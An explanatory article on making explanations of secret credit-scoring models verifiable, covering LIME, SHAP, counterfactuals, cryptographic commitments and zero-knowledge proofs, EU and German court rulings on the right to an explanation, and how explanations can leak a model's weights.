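# Verifiable Explanations for Confidential Machine-Learning Models

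## What is being explained, what is kept secret and what would be proved?

A verifiable explanation gives the reasons for an automated decision, together with evidence linking those reasons to the model that made the decision. Such evidence is needed when a company uses a machine-learning model (a program whose numerical settings come from training on past data) to make decisions about people and keeps the model secret. A person denied a loan, an insurance claim or a job interview may receive reasons but cannot check them against the model. Work on the problem draws on explainable machine learning, which provides methods for producing the reasons, and on cryptography, which provides ways to prove facts about secret data without revealing the data.

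### A refused loan

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. A 32-year-old who earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in a current account applies for a loan. The bank's automated system rejects the application, and the bank advises the applicant to raise the balance to $14,000 and apply again.

An American lender would also have to give the applicant its principal reasons. *Comment for 1002.9*, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on credit notices, advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and requires that the reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender may write just "length of residence", without adding that the applicant's was too short.

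Suppose the bank's model computes a score by adding the applicant's income to twice the account balance, both in thousands of dollars. The bank lends if the score is at least 78. Age is also an input but doesn't affect the score. This applicant scores 50 + 2 × 4 = 58, and a balance of $14,000 would raise the score to exactly 78.

The bank is the *company*, which holds the model, makes the decision and supplies the explanation. The applicant is the *customer*. An *auditor* is a third party, such as a regulator or a researcher, who checks the model or its explanations.

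| Item | In the loan case | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Age 32, income $50,000, balance $4,000 | Bank and applicant |
| Output | A score of 58, hence a refusal | Bank; the applicant may learn only of the refusal |
| Weights | 1 for income, 2 for balance, 0 for age | Bank |
| Training data | Records of past borrowers | Bank |
| Explanation | "Account balance, income" | The bank produces it and sends it to the applicant |

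A *confidential model* is one whose weights and training data the company withholds from customers and the public. Customers may not know all the inputs either, since a lender may add a credit report that the applicant has never read.

Handing over the weights would do little for most applicants anyway. Three weights and a pass mark are easy to write down, but Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* that the internal state of a modern model can consist of millions of interdependent variables, which are extremely hard to convey to a layperson.

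### Three ways to explain one refusal

Many methods therefore leave the model as it is and produce a separate explanation of one of its outputs. Researchers call these explanations post hoc because they come after the decision. They describe the model rather than the world. For example, under the CFPB commentary, a lender must disclose "age of automobile" if the age of an applicant's car was a principal reason for a refusal, even if the applicant cannot see what the car has to do with creditworthiness.

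**LIME.** Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed to approximate a complicated model by a simple linear one that holds only near a single case. Their method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), has several variants. In the version that Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, set out for a system that proves explanations cryptographically, it takes a customer's inputs x and a model f through five steps:

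1. Sample n artificial customers z₁, …, zₙ near x.
2. Run the model on each of them and record the outputs f(zᵢ).
3. Give each artificial customer a weight πᵢ = exp(−distance(x, zᵢ)²/σ²), so that close neighbours count for more.
4. Find the coefficients w that minimise Σ πᵢ (f(zᵢ) − w·zᵢ)² + ‖w‖₁.
5. Report the K coefficients that are largest in absolute size, with the inputs they belong to.

The term ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the coefficients' absolute sizes. It pushes small coefficients to zero, which keeps the list short. One entry of each zᵢ can be fixed at 1 to give the linear model a constant term. σ controls how quickly a neighbour's weight falls with distance. The usual LIME software sets it to 0.75 times the square root of the number of inputs, or about 1.3 for the bank's three inputs. If distances are measured in units of each input's typical spread, a neighbour at distance 1 has a weight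 of 0.55, and one at distance 2 has a weight of 0.09.

On the bank's score, the fit gives coefficients close to 2 for balance, 1 for income and 0 for age. With K = 2, the applicant sees account balance listed first, then income. Because the neighbours are chosen at random, two runs on a more complicated model can produce different lists for the same person.

**SHAP.** Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took their method from game theory, where Shapley values divide a joint gain among the players. SHAP divides the gap between the customer's output and the average output among the inputs. Let v(S) be the average output when the inputs in a set S have the customer's values and the others vary as they do across a reference group. With d inputs in all, input j receives

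φⱼ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S of the other inputs. The factorials average the effect of input j over all the orders in which one could fill in the customer's values one at a time. These contributions and the average output add up exactly to the customer's output.

For a linear score with independent inputs, the formula simplifies to weight × (applicant's value − average value). If the average applicant earns $60,000 and has $12,000 in the account, the average score is 84. Income then contributes 1 × (50 − 60) = −10 and balance contributes 2 × (4 − 12) = −16. Adding both contributions to the average gives the applicant's score, 84 − 10 − 16 = 58.

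Averaging over orders matters when inputs interact. Suppose the model also subtracts 12 points when income is under $55,000 and balance is under $5,000. If the baseline is one typical applicant with average figures, the penalty appears only when the second of the two values is added. Each value comes second in half of the orders, so SHAP attributes 6 points of the penalty to each. Exact SHAP values require an average for every possible set of inputs, about a million sets for 20 inputs, and practical software usually estimates them by sampling.

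SHAP and LIME measure different things, so their results can differ without either being wrong. For an applicant who earned exactly the average $60,000, income would have a SHAP value of zero but a LIME coefficient near 1.

The reference group matters as much as the method. The CFPB commentary accepts two ways of picking reasons from a credit score. The lender can find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or below the average of those who only just passed. Compared with all applicants, the applicant is 16 points short on balance and 10 on income, so balance comes first. But if those who only just passed earned $68,000 on average and had $5,000 in the account, the applicant is 18 points short on income and 2 on balance, so income comes first. Both lists are true of the same model, and the rule allows both.

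A **counterfactual explanation** is a nearby input that would have received a different decision. Wachter and colleagues give the example of an applicant who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 but would have got it with £45,000. The bank's advice about the $14,000 balance has the same form.

There are usually many counterfactuals to choose from. An income of $70,000 with the old balance would also reach 78. The nearest passing point, by straight-line distance in dollars, is an income of $54,000 with a balance of $12,000. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call the closest point with a different decision a strong counterfactual and any point with a different decision a weak one. In practice the search is heuristic, so a company that promises the closest point may deliver only a weak counterfactual. One more query to the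 model would show whether a balance of $14,000 is enough, but not whether a smaller change would also have been enough.

### Same model, correctly computed, faithful

An applicant who doubts the bank's list of reasons might want proof of any of these claims:

- **Same model.** The model that produced the explanation is the one that refused the loan.
- **Correctly computed.** The bank ran the stated explanation method, with the stated settings, on the stated model.
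- **Faithful.** The explanation matches how the model behaves, in general or near the applicant's case.

An explanation can be computed correctly and still not explain the decision. Suppose the bank's real model also subtracts 15 points for certain postcodes. The bank keeps a second model without the postcode rule, runs LIME on that one correctly, and sends the applicant the result. The explanation is faithful to the second model, but the refusal came from the first. Yadav and colleagues call this model swapping. They ask that the company use the same model for every customer, beyond having the explanation and decision come from the same model in one case.

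The bank may instead have only one model. LIME ranks postcode first, but an employee deletes it, and the applicant receives the remaining two reasons. The same-model claim then holds, but the claim of correct computation fails. The omission is hard to notice from outside because each reason on the list is still true of the model.

A bank can also act honestly throughout and still send out an unfaithful explanation. Suppose another model uses the share of a credit limit that the applicant has drawn, and gives a score of 50 at the applicant's 30% but 60 at both 20% and 40%. LIME samples neighbours evenly on either side, and the best straight line through them is flat. The input's coefficient is therefore zero and the explanation omits it, although a move to 20% or 40% would raise the score by 10 points. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged when they introduced LIME that if a model is highly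 non-linear even close to the case being explained, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

An explanation can also be faithful when there is no computation to prove. For example, a loan officer who knows the scoring rule by heart could correctly write "account balance" on the notice without running any explanation method.

Once the bank has fixed the method, the settings and the model, an explanation is either computed correctly or not, but its faithfulness is a matter of degree and must be measured over a particular region of inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues ask for local fidelity, which means agreement with the model near the case being explained, and they warn that an explanation can have this without describing the model as a whole. Yadav and colleagues measure local fidelity as the share of nearby points on which the predictions of LIME's simple model and the real model match.

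An explanation can also be faithful without being useful. One that merely repeats the model's output is perfectly faithful, as Günther and colleagues observe in their 2025 paper, but it is useless. "Refused because the score was below 78" comes close to merely repeating the output.

### What outsiders can see

How much of this anyone can check depends on what they have access to. *Black-box access* is the ability to send inputs to a model and see its outputs, without seeing its weights, code or training data. *White-box access* also allows someone to see the model's weights and the intermediate values it computes on the way to an output, and to train it further. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) places degrees of grey-box access between the two and adds a separate category, outside-the-box access, for training data, source code,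 documentation and the company's own test results. An auditor who has all the weights may still lack these materials.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) describes black-box access as the weakest form of access to a trained model and argues that auditors need at least that much. An applicant refused by a bank has less, because they know only one set of inputs and one decision and cannot submit fifty variants of the application to see how the decision changes.

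None of the three kinds of explanation strictly needs the weights. LIME treats the model as a black box, SHAP has sampling versions that do the same, and a counterfactual search only has to try different inputs. An auditor who could query the bank's system freely could therefore recompute the applicant's explanation without seeing the weights. The bank would have to disclose its settings, including how it drew the random neighbours, and the auditor would have to trust that the system contains the model that refused the loan.

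### Fixing a secret and proving something about it

A cryptographic *commitment* addresses that last worry. It is a short published value that fixes a secret without revealing it. The bank feeds its weights and a random number into a public procedure and publishes the result before it takes any applications. The value is *hiding*, meaning that nobody can learn the weights from it. It is also *binding*, meaning that it is computationally infeasible for the bank to find different weights that fit the same value. This is weaker than impossible but good enough in practice. The bank never has to open the commitment by revealing its weights.

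*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) explains the use of commitments with the example of an insurance company that has passed an audit. Its customers want to know that it still decides claims with the model that passed, and the company wants to keep that model private. A commitment gives everyone a fixed point to compare later decisions with. But a commitment alone proves little, because a bank could commit to a harmless model and go on refusing loans with a different one.

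The bank could give the applicant a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a statement about secret data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. NIST, the US standards institute, counts it among the important techniques of privacy-enhancing cryptography. *A Survey on the Applications of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Lavin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to work by Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff in the 1980s. The bank is the *prover*, and it convinces the *verifier*, which is software acting for the applicant. The secret that makes the statement true is called the *witness*, and for the refused loan it is the set of weights. The statement could be that some set of weights fits the published commitment, leads to a refusal on these inputs, and yields this explanation when LIME runs on it with these settings.

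Such a proof must be *complete*: if the statement is true and both sides follow the procedure, the applicant's check succeeds. It must be *sound*: if the statement is false, the bank has only a negligible chance of passing the check. In many practical systems, soundness holds only against a cheat with realistic computing power, as does the binding of commitments. It must also be *zero-knowledge*: the applicant could have produced everything they see during the exchange alone, without the weights, so they learn only that the statement is true. This last guarantee covers only the proof, so the refusal and the explanation still disclose whatever they would have disclosed without it.

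What the applicant can verify depends on what the proved statement includes. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a provider that returns each output with a proof that the committed model produced it, which the user can check using only the public commitment. For the applicant, this would prove that the model produced the refusal, but it wouldn't prove the reasons given. Joshua Kroll's *Accountable Algorithms* had earlier proposed commitments and zero-knowledge proofs as evidence for people affected by automated decisions. ExpProof includes the explanation in the statement, so it proves both the same-model claim and that the explanation was computed correctly. It lists faithfulness as a separate condition and tests it by experiment. To prove faithfulness, someone would first have to express it as a computation, such as checking that LIME's simple model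 and the bank's real one agree on at least 90% of 1,000 nearby points, and justify the 90% threshold.

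## Why is the company's word not enough for the person affected?

The bank in the loan example could send a false list of reasons, and the applicant would have no way to tell. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already requires companies to explain some automated decisions. A case from Vienna tested whether the recipient of such an explanation can also demand the means to check it.

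### A phone contract for €10 a month

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a European Court of Justice case, a mobile phone operator refused to enter into or extend a €10-a-month contract with a customer known only as CK. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a firm that rates people's creditworthiness for other businesses.

One firm had computed the score and another had refused the contract, so each could say that the explanation was the other's responsibility. The Court had dealt with this gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient relies heavily on it when dealing with the customer. The scoring firm must then give the customer "meaningful information about the logic involved" under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR.

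CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to provide that information. The firm went to court, arguing that because of a trade secret it did not have to tell her more than it already had. It had told her, among other things, that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that the information the firm had given CK did not let her understand how it had arrived at her score. The ruling became final.

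The firm gave CK no further information after losing in court. She asked the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, to do so. The city refused on the ground that the firm had done its duty. CK then took the city to the Vienna Administrative Court.

The Vienna court saw clear signs that the information the firm gave CK was false. That information, which included a score, showed that she had very good credit standing, but the actual profiling had rated her not creditworthy, even for payments of €10 a month.

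CK could spot the problem only because the two results contradicted each other. If the firm had sent her a poor score with plausible but false reasons, she would have had no evidence against them. The contradiction doesn't prove that anyone lied. The firm may have calculated one profile for the operator and a different one for CK, in which case both could be correctly computed and the claim that they came from the same model would still be false.

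### What CK would have needed

The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what Dun & Bradstreet had to hand over. The expert's minimum was:

- the personal data that the firm had processed to form each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that CK had received for each factor
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value.

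A scoring rule may give everyone aged 30 to 39 the same number of points. A customer who doesn't know where the age intervals begin and end can't tell whether the firm put her in the right one.

With these four items, CK could have recalculated her own score, but that is a weak test because many formulas produce the same score for one person. Suppose the bank in the loan example told its applicant that the score is 1.08 times income plus the account balance, when the real rule is income plus twice the balance. The applicant would calculate 1.08 × 50 + 4 = 58, which matches the score the bank reported. An applicant who believed the false rule would expect another $10,000 in the account to raise the score to 68, which is still too low for a loan, when it would actually raise the score to 78 and the bank would lend.

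Other people's scores show that the false rule is wrong. Someone with an income of $60,000 and a balance of $12,000 scores 84 under the real rule and 76.8 under the false one. If a rule has three unknown weights, three people's inputs and scores are normally enough to work them out, and each further record can be used to check the result.

The expert therefore asked that the firm also provide a list of scores from the six months before and the six months after it scored CK, all calculated with the same rule, so that she could verify the accuracy of the four items. Having scores from both before and after hers might also reveal whether the firm had applied a special rule to her.

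Such a list would be useful only if it included the inputs behind each score, and those are other people's personal data. A dishonest firm could also fill the list with invented people scored by the false rule, and CK would find that every line matched. To rule that out, someone would have to compare the list with the scores the firm actually sold to its clients, or the firm would need to have published a commitment to its rule before it scored anyone.

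The Vienna court accepted the expert's view that only disclosure on this scale would allow anyone to verify the firm's information. It added that if the GDPR does not guarantee the customer a chance to verify, the right to an explanation becomes "meaningless and useless", since any company could then provide incorrect information.

The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice, in question 3(a), whether information is "meaningful" only if it is broad enough for the customer to determine whether it is accurate. The court took accuracy to depend on "whether the automatic decision specifically requested was actually based on the information provided". This is mainly the same-model claim, but it also involves faithfulness, since a decision is hardly based on reasons that played no part in it.

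### What the Court of Justice answered

The Court answered question 3(a) together with two questions about the content of the explanation. It rephrased all three as whether CK could demand an exhaustive explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. The rephrased question no longer included verification, and the answer omits the word "exhaustive".

The Court held that a customer may require the company to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using her personal data to reach a specific result, such as a credit profile. The explanation must give relevant information in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form. The Court called this a genuine right to an explanation, and derived it from the purpose of letting people express their view of an automated decision and contest it.

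Under the judgment, the customer must be able to understand which of her personal data the company used and how. The company cannot use the complexity of its calculations as an excuse. Nor can it simply send a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, since neither is concise and intelligible enough. For profiling like CK's, the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the company to tell her to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

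A counterfactual is easy to understand, but CK could hardly have tested one. The bank's applicant can test one by saving up $10,000 and applying again, provided the bank hasn't changed its model in the meantime. The expert's examples of CK's data were her date of birth, address and sex. If the firm had told her that a customer ten years older would have passed, she couldn't have changed her age to check, so she would have had to take the firm's word for it.

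The Court confirmed that a customer may verify whether the personal data behind a decision are correct, under the general right of access to one's own data, but it gave her no separate right to verify what she has been told about the rule that turned those data into a score. Advocate General Jean Richard de la Tour, who advised the Court on the case, had proposed in September 2024 that the information should be complete enough for the person to verify its accuracy. The Court adopted other parts of his opinion but left this condition out.

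It did address the contradiction in CK's case. If the firm had failed to give her the profile it prepared for the phone operator, she could demand that profile as her own personal data. If the actual profile differed from the result of "equal weighting", the firm had to explain the difference and how it had reached the actual result.

A company breaches the GDPR if it explains a procedure that it did not apply. Fines for violating the rights of the people whose data it uses can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. These penalties are the best reason to think that a company's word might be enough, since a large lender would risk a great deal by misleading one applicant.

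But a fine deters a company only to the extent that it expects to be caught. CK had evidence of an obvious contradiction and a final court ruling in her favour, yet the enforcing authority still accepted the firm's position. More than five years passed between that ruling and the Court of Justice's judgment. Few people would pursue a dispute over a €10 contract that far, especially without such a contradiction.

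The judgment also leaves a tension between giving people an explanation they can understand and giving them one they can check. The expert wanted CK to have a formula and a year of scores so that she could calculate with them. The Court wanted something short that she could understand, but a short explanation usually leaves out what she would need to redo the calculation. Both demands can be met if the evidence is separate from the explanation. A customer could read two sentences of reasons while software on her phone checks a proof that the reasons came from the right model.

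### Trade secrets go to a court or an authority

Dun & Bradstreet had claimed trade secrecy from the start. EU law defines a trade secret as information that is secret, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. The weights of a scoring model can easily meet all three conditions. Under Austrian law, people generally had no right to access their data if doing so would compromise a business or trade secret.

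The Court held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exclusion. A company that believes its explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's personal data must hand the allegedly protected information to the competent authority or court. The authority or court weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the customer may see. It may order full or partial disclosure to her, but no more than she needs for an effective remedy and a fair trial. The decision may limit what she learns, but under the GDPR's preamble she should not be refused all information.

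The Vienna court had asked whether the authority or court should also verify that the company's information is accurate, including by examining the data of other people who had gone through the same profiling. The Court's answer covers only the weighing of interests and the extent of access, so it imposes no duty to recompute the score or compare the explanation with the model. A data protection authority could still do so, since the GDPR empowers it to obtain all the information it needs for its tasks and binds its staff to secrecy. The GDPR also requires authorities to investigate complaints, but only "to the extent appropriate".

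Under this procedure, the customer has to trust an official instead of the company, and that official has seen the secret but may not have tested anything. The procedure also rests on the assumption that checking requires disclosure, so it settles only who may see the secret. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid the disclosure for any claim that the company can state as a computation.

### SCHUFA loses an argument and wins four appeals

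German courts have since had to apply these rules on a much larger scale. SCHUFA says it holds data on about 68 million people, nearly the whole adult population of Germany, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv). Companies routinely check the credit of people who open a current account or sign a mobile phone contract.

Before the GDPR, German law let SCHUFA keep its formula and weights secret, as the Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2014. According to conference slides by Blasek (2025), customers received plenty of general information and a rough account of the method, such as its use of logistic regression, but not which items of data entered the calculation or with what weight. Independent external experts reviewed the scoring method, and SCHUFA disclosed it to its supervisory authority. Such reviews can establish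 that a method is statistically sound, but not that the letter to a particular customer is true.

Four people who had received letters from SCHUFA in 2023 sued to find out how it had calculated their scores and to recover their pre-trial legal costs, as *SCHUFA-Auskunft* (Schebitz, 2026) explains. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) describes the letters, drawing on the written judgments. Each contained a table of the scores SCHUFA had sent to its clients in the previous twelve months, with the date, the probability that the customer would pay, and a risk rating for each type of data. The types included past payment defaults, credit activity in the last year, use of credit, length of credit history, and general data such as date of birth and gender.

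A customer could therefore see that SCHUFA rated, say, the length of their credit history as risky, but not how much this counted, so they could not work out how the ratings led to the score. The higher regional court in Dresden ordered SCHUFA in October 2025 to provide more information, and SCHUFA appealed.

On 21 October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice decided all four cases (I ZR 227/25 to 230/25). According to Rijo, the court rejected SCHUFA's general claim that explaining how it weighs data would reveal a protected algorithm. If a score was decisive for whether a business would deal with someone, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and weighed those ratings against each other. Nicolas (2026) adds in *SCHUFA-Urteil* that the 2023 letters do not satisfy this right where customers have it.

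SCHUFA nevertheless won the appeals. The court set the Dresden judgment aside "insofar as it was decided against the defendant" and sent the cases back for a new hearing. SCHUFA does not have to explain every score, so Dresden must now examine whether each one was decisive for an adverse decision, and only then settle how detailed the explanation has to be. The claimants must also redraft two parts of their requests, which the court found too vague. For now, SCHUFA does not have to disclose anything more, as Hesse (2026) points out in *SCHUFA vor Gericht*.

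The court did ease the customer's burden of proof somewhat. In principle, customers must show that the score was decisive, but they cannot see how a bank reached its decision, and a credit bureau can object that it can't either. Courts will therefore presume that the score was decisive if the customer shows that SCHUFA sent a score to a business and that the business made an adverse decision soon afterwards. Customers can usually establish both facts. Six higher regional courts, named in the judgments, had demanded more. In the critical commentary *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, Hubrig (2026) compares the presumption to inferring lightning from the thunder that follows it.

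Hubrig welcomes that part of the rulings but objects to the rest, under which people who merely want to know how SCHUFA rates them have no right to the deeper explanation. They gain that right only after failing to get a loan or a flat, which in Hubrig's view turns a right of self-determination into a tool for limiting damage.

Austria's highest administrative court has set a similar limit. In June 2026 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) overturned a ruling that had favoured a man whose credit score a mail-order company had looked up in April 2019. The lower court had found that a poor score could lead to an automatic refusal to let a customer pay by invoice or in instalments, but not that anyone had refused him anything. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof held that the right to an explanation requires a concrete decision with significant effects on the person, not the mere possibility of one. The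 German presumption would not have helped him, since it applies only once there is an adverse decision.

Delay can prevent a customer from verifying an explanation. The German claimants are still arguing about letters from 2023, and since the spring of 2026 SCHUFA has been replacing the model behind those letters with a new score based on twelve published criteria. An explanation SCHUFA writes after the new hearing will describe a model it may no longer use. Unless somebody preserved the old model, or SCHUFA committed to it at the time, nobody can confirm that the explanation belongs to the model that produced the scores.

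Another problem is that one person has several scores. SCHUFA calculates the "base score" only for consumers' own use, and the German court doubted whether the right to an explanation covers it. Blasek gives an example of a person with a base score of 99.62% and separate industry scores of 9,955 for banks, 9,947 for cooperative banks and 9,988 for mail order. Even an accurate account of the base score would not explain why a bank had refused this person a loan. The same confusion arose in CK's case, where the customer saw one result and the phone company acted on another.

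A new provision on scoring in Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, § 37a, took effect on 20 November 2026. The February draft banned the use of address data without exception, and the industry association Bitkom (2026) objected to the ban. Customers couldn't tell whether a bureau was obeying such a ban from the list of reasons it gave them. The list would leave out the address if the bureau obeyed the ban, but also if it used the address without mentioning it.

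### Other duties to explain

More specialised laws also require lenders and other companies to explain decisions. Three of them apply to the refused loan, depending on where the applicant lives.

| Duty | Who must explain | What they must explain |
|---|---|---|
| Directive (EU) 2023/2225 on consumer credit, Article 18(8) | A lender that used automated processing of personal data to assess creditworthiness, if the consumer asks | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision |
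| EU AI Act, Article 86 | An organisation that used a listed high-risk AI system, such as one for credit scoring, for a decision that significantly affects someone, if that person asks | The system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision |
| US Regulation B, section 1002.9 | A lender that refuses credit or takes other adverse action, either in its notice or if the applicant asks | The specific principal reasons |

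None of these provisions requires anyone to check an explanation before the customer receives it. They differ in what happens if the customer doubts it.

The consumer credit directive, which has applied through national laws since 20 November 2026, entitles consumers to human intervention, including the right to ask for a review of the assessment and the decision. The lender carries out the review itself. An honest lender may find a mistake this way, but the review does little for a consumer who suspects the lender of hiding the real reasons.

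Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation even if an employee made the final decision with the system's help, so it covers decisions that the GDPR's rules on automated decisions may miss. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right. The authorities that enforce the Act can demand documentation from companies, but Article 86 does not require them to test individual explanations.

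The starting date of Article 86 of the EU AI Act is not entirely clear. The Act as adopted in 2024 made the article applicable from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems, in some cases until December 2027. The proposal did not name Article 86, but it covered the provision that defines which systems are high-risk, and Article 86 depends on that definition. If the requirements are postponed in this form, a bank could argue that its scoring system does not yet count as high-risk and that the bank therefore owes no explanation under the Act.

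**Regulation B** is the most explicit of the three about truth, because the CFPB's commentary on it requires accurate reasons. A lender may not simply write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards. The changes to Regulation B that the CFPB proposed in November 2025 did not address these notices. They chiefly concerned special lending programmes and discrimination claims based on statistical effects.

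Any check again comes afterwards. Lenders must generally keep the records of a consumer's application and a copy of the notice for 25 months, so a supervisor can compare the two. Applicants can also sue for damages, but they first have to suspect that the stated reason is false, and a notice like "account balance, income" would give them no grounds for suspicion.

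## Why keep the model secret, and how much do explanations already reveal?

If a company published its model's weights, customers could rerun the calculation themselves, and the main open question would be whether the company was using the published model. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) gives three reasons a company might refuse to publish: the model has competitive value, people might game it, and it might leak information about the people whose data trained it.

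### Three reasons for secrecy

Companies have a real commercial reason to keep their models secret. Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025), in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, write that the value of many models depends on their secrecy, and that lenders would not use a model that outsiders could easily reverse-engineer. But a secret model isn't necessarily more accurate. COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again after release, needs more than 130 inputs. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, reports that three simple rules using only age and the number of past crimes are equally accurate. A vendor would probably struggle to charge for each use of three rules that anyone can memorise, so in a case like this secrecy protects the vendor's income.

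The danger of gaming depends on the input. The refused loan applicant could borrow $10,000 from a relative, leave it in the account for a week and apply again. The score would rise from 58 to 78 with no change in the applicant's ability to repay. A higher salary would improve both the score and the ability to repay, and nobody can change their age. Secrecy therefore helps only with inputs that people can change without changing the risk. Even for this kind of input, the bank revealed how to raise the score when it advised the applicant to reach $14,000. Milli and colleagues name gaming as a valid concern but do not test it. SCHUFA now publishes the twelve criteria behind its new score, so at least one large credit bureau can tolerate some of this risk.

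The privacy reason has experiments behind it, but they show a serious leak only for some models and some kinds of explanation.

### The case against secret models

Rudin argues that companies should make high-stakes decisions with models simple enough for people to read, instead of explaining complicated ones afterwards. An explanation that matched the model everywhere would be equivalent to the model, so a simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the customer can't tell which. Complicated models also make mistakes more likely. If clerks mistype each of 130 inputs 1% of the time, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error.

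Rudin calls the usual reply, that simple models must predict less accurately, a myth. She finds that deep neural networks often do no better than much simpler models on tables of meaningful inputs, such as credit data. In a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results helped far more, because it exposed errors in the data. This is good evidence against a general trade-off between simplicity and accuracy, but it doesn't rule one out in a particular case, and a lender with millions of loans may care about 1%. Rudin allows that some applications might need a black box, though she had not come across one.

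She concedes more to the reply about investment. Companies that charge for each prediction could lose their profits if a readable model replaced theirs, and she sees no solution except policy. Her later paper with Zhong and Chen takes a middle position, in which the company's model is readable but outsiders never see all of it. They worry that companies unable to protect a readable model will keep using black boxes and unfaithful explanations.

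### One explanation can give away a linear model

A company that keeps its weights secret still reveals something about them each time it explains a decision. This is easiest to see in a linear model such as the bank's. With d inputs, the score is w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b, so an outsider has to find d weights and a constant.

The outsider can recover the weights and constant from scores alone with d + 1 well-chosen queries. The first asks for the score at a starting point, and each of the others raises one of the d inputs by one unit from that point. For the bank, an age of 32, an income of 50 and a balance of 4 (both in thousands of dollars) give a score of 58. Raising only the age by one year leaves the score at 58, raising only the income by one thousand dollars gives 59, and raising only the balance by one thousand dollars gives 60. The weights are therefore 0, 1 and 2, and the constant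 is 58 − 50 − 2 × 4 = 0.

A *gradient* explanation gives the rate at which the score changes with each input. For a linear score, these rates are the weights, so a single explanation reveals all of them, as Milli and colleagues point out. One score then gives the constant. Logistic regression turns a linear score into a probability p, and its gradient is p(1 − p) times the weights, so anyone who also knows p can divide by p(1 − p) to recover them. For a logistic model with 784 inputs and no constant, recovering the weights takes one gradient and one probability, compared with 784 probabilities without explanations.

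LIME's coefficients for the bank's score are also close to 0, 1 and 2. A letter that listed them would reveal nearly the whole formula, while one that said only "account balance, income" would reveal just which inputs count most.

Counterfactuals can be just as revealing, even if the customer never sees a score. In *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*, Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) prove that one exactly closest counterfactual reveals a linear decision rule if the company uses a smooth distance measure, such as straight-line distance. With straight-line distance, the shortest route to the line dividing refusals from loans meets it at a right angle, so the changes are in proportion to the weights. The refused applicant's nearest passing point was an income of $54,000 with a balance of $12,000. In thousands of dollars, income changed by 4 and balance by 8, while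 age did not change, so the weights for age, income and balance are in the ratio 0 : 1 : 2. The point also lies on the dividing line, so the pass mark must be 54 + 2 × 12 = 78.

The bank's actual advice, a balance of $14,000, reveals much less. It is the closest point if distance means the sum of the changes, a measure under which the closest point often changes only one input. Otto and colleagues need up to d + 1 counterfactuals under such distances. They need twice as many if the company offers *robust* counterfactuals, which leave a safety margin so that a small slip doesn't turn the approval back into a refusal.

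| What an outsider can ask for | Enough for the bank's three inputs | Enough for d inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 4 | d + 1 |
| Gradients | 1, plus 1 score | 1, plus 1 score |
| Closest counterfactuals, straight-line distance | 1 | 1 |
| Closest counterfactuals, sum of changes | 4 | d + 1 |
| Robust counterfactuals, sum of changes | 4, plus 4 yes-or-no decisions | d + 1, plus d + 1 decisions |

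The counterfactual results assume that every input can take any value and that the company finds the closest point. But a search that overshoots the dividing line gives little protection. *DualCF* (Wang, Qian and Miao, 2022) asks for a counterfactual and then for a counterfactual of that counterfactual. For a linear model, the pair is enough to build a copy that always agrees with the original.

Banks still use such models. Otto and colleagues note that banking rules favour them because they are interpretable. The researchers' results also cover logistic regression, which SCHUFA used for its older scores.

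### More complicated models leak more slowly

*SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) compares 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. In thirteen, the attacker tries to copy the model; in nine, to find out whose data trained it; and in four, to reconstruct somebody's private inputs. One study appears in two of these groups.

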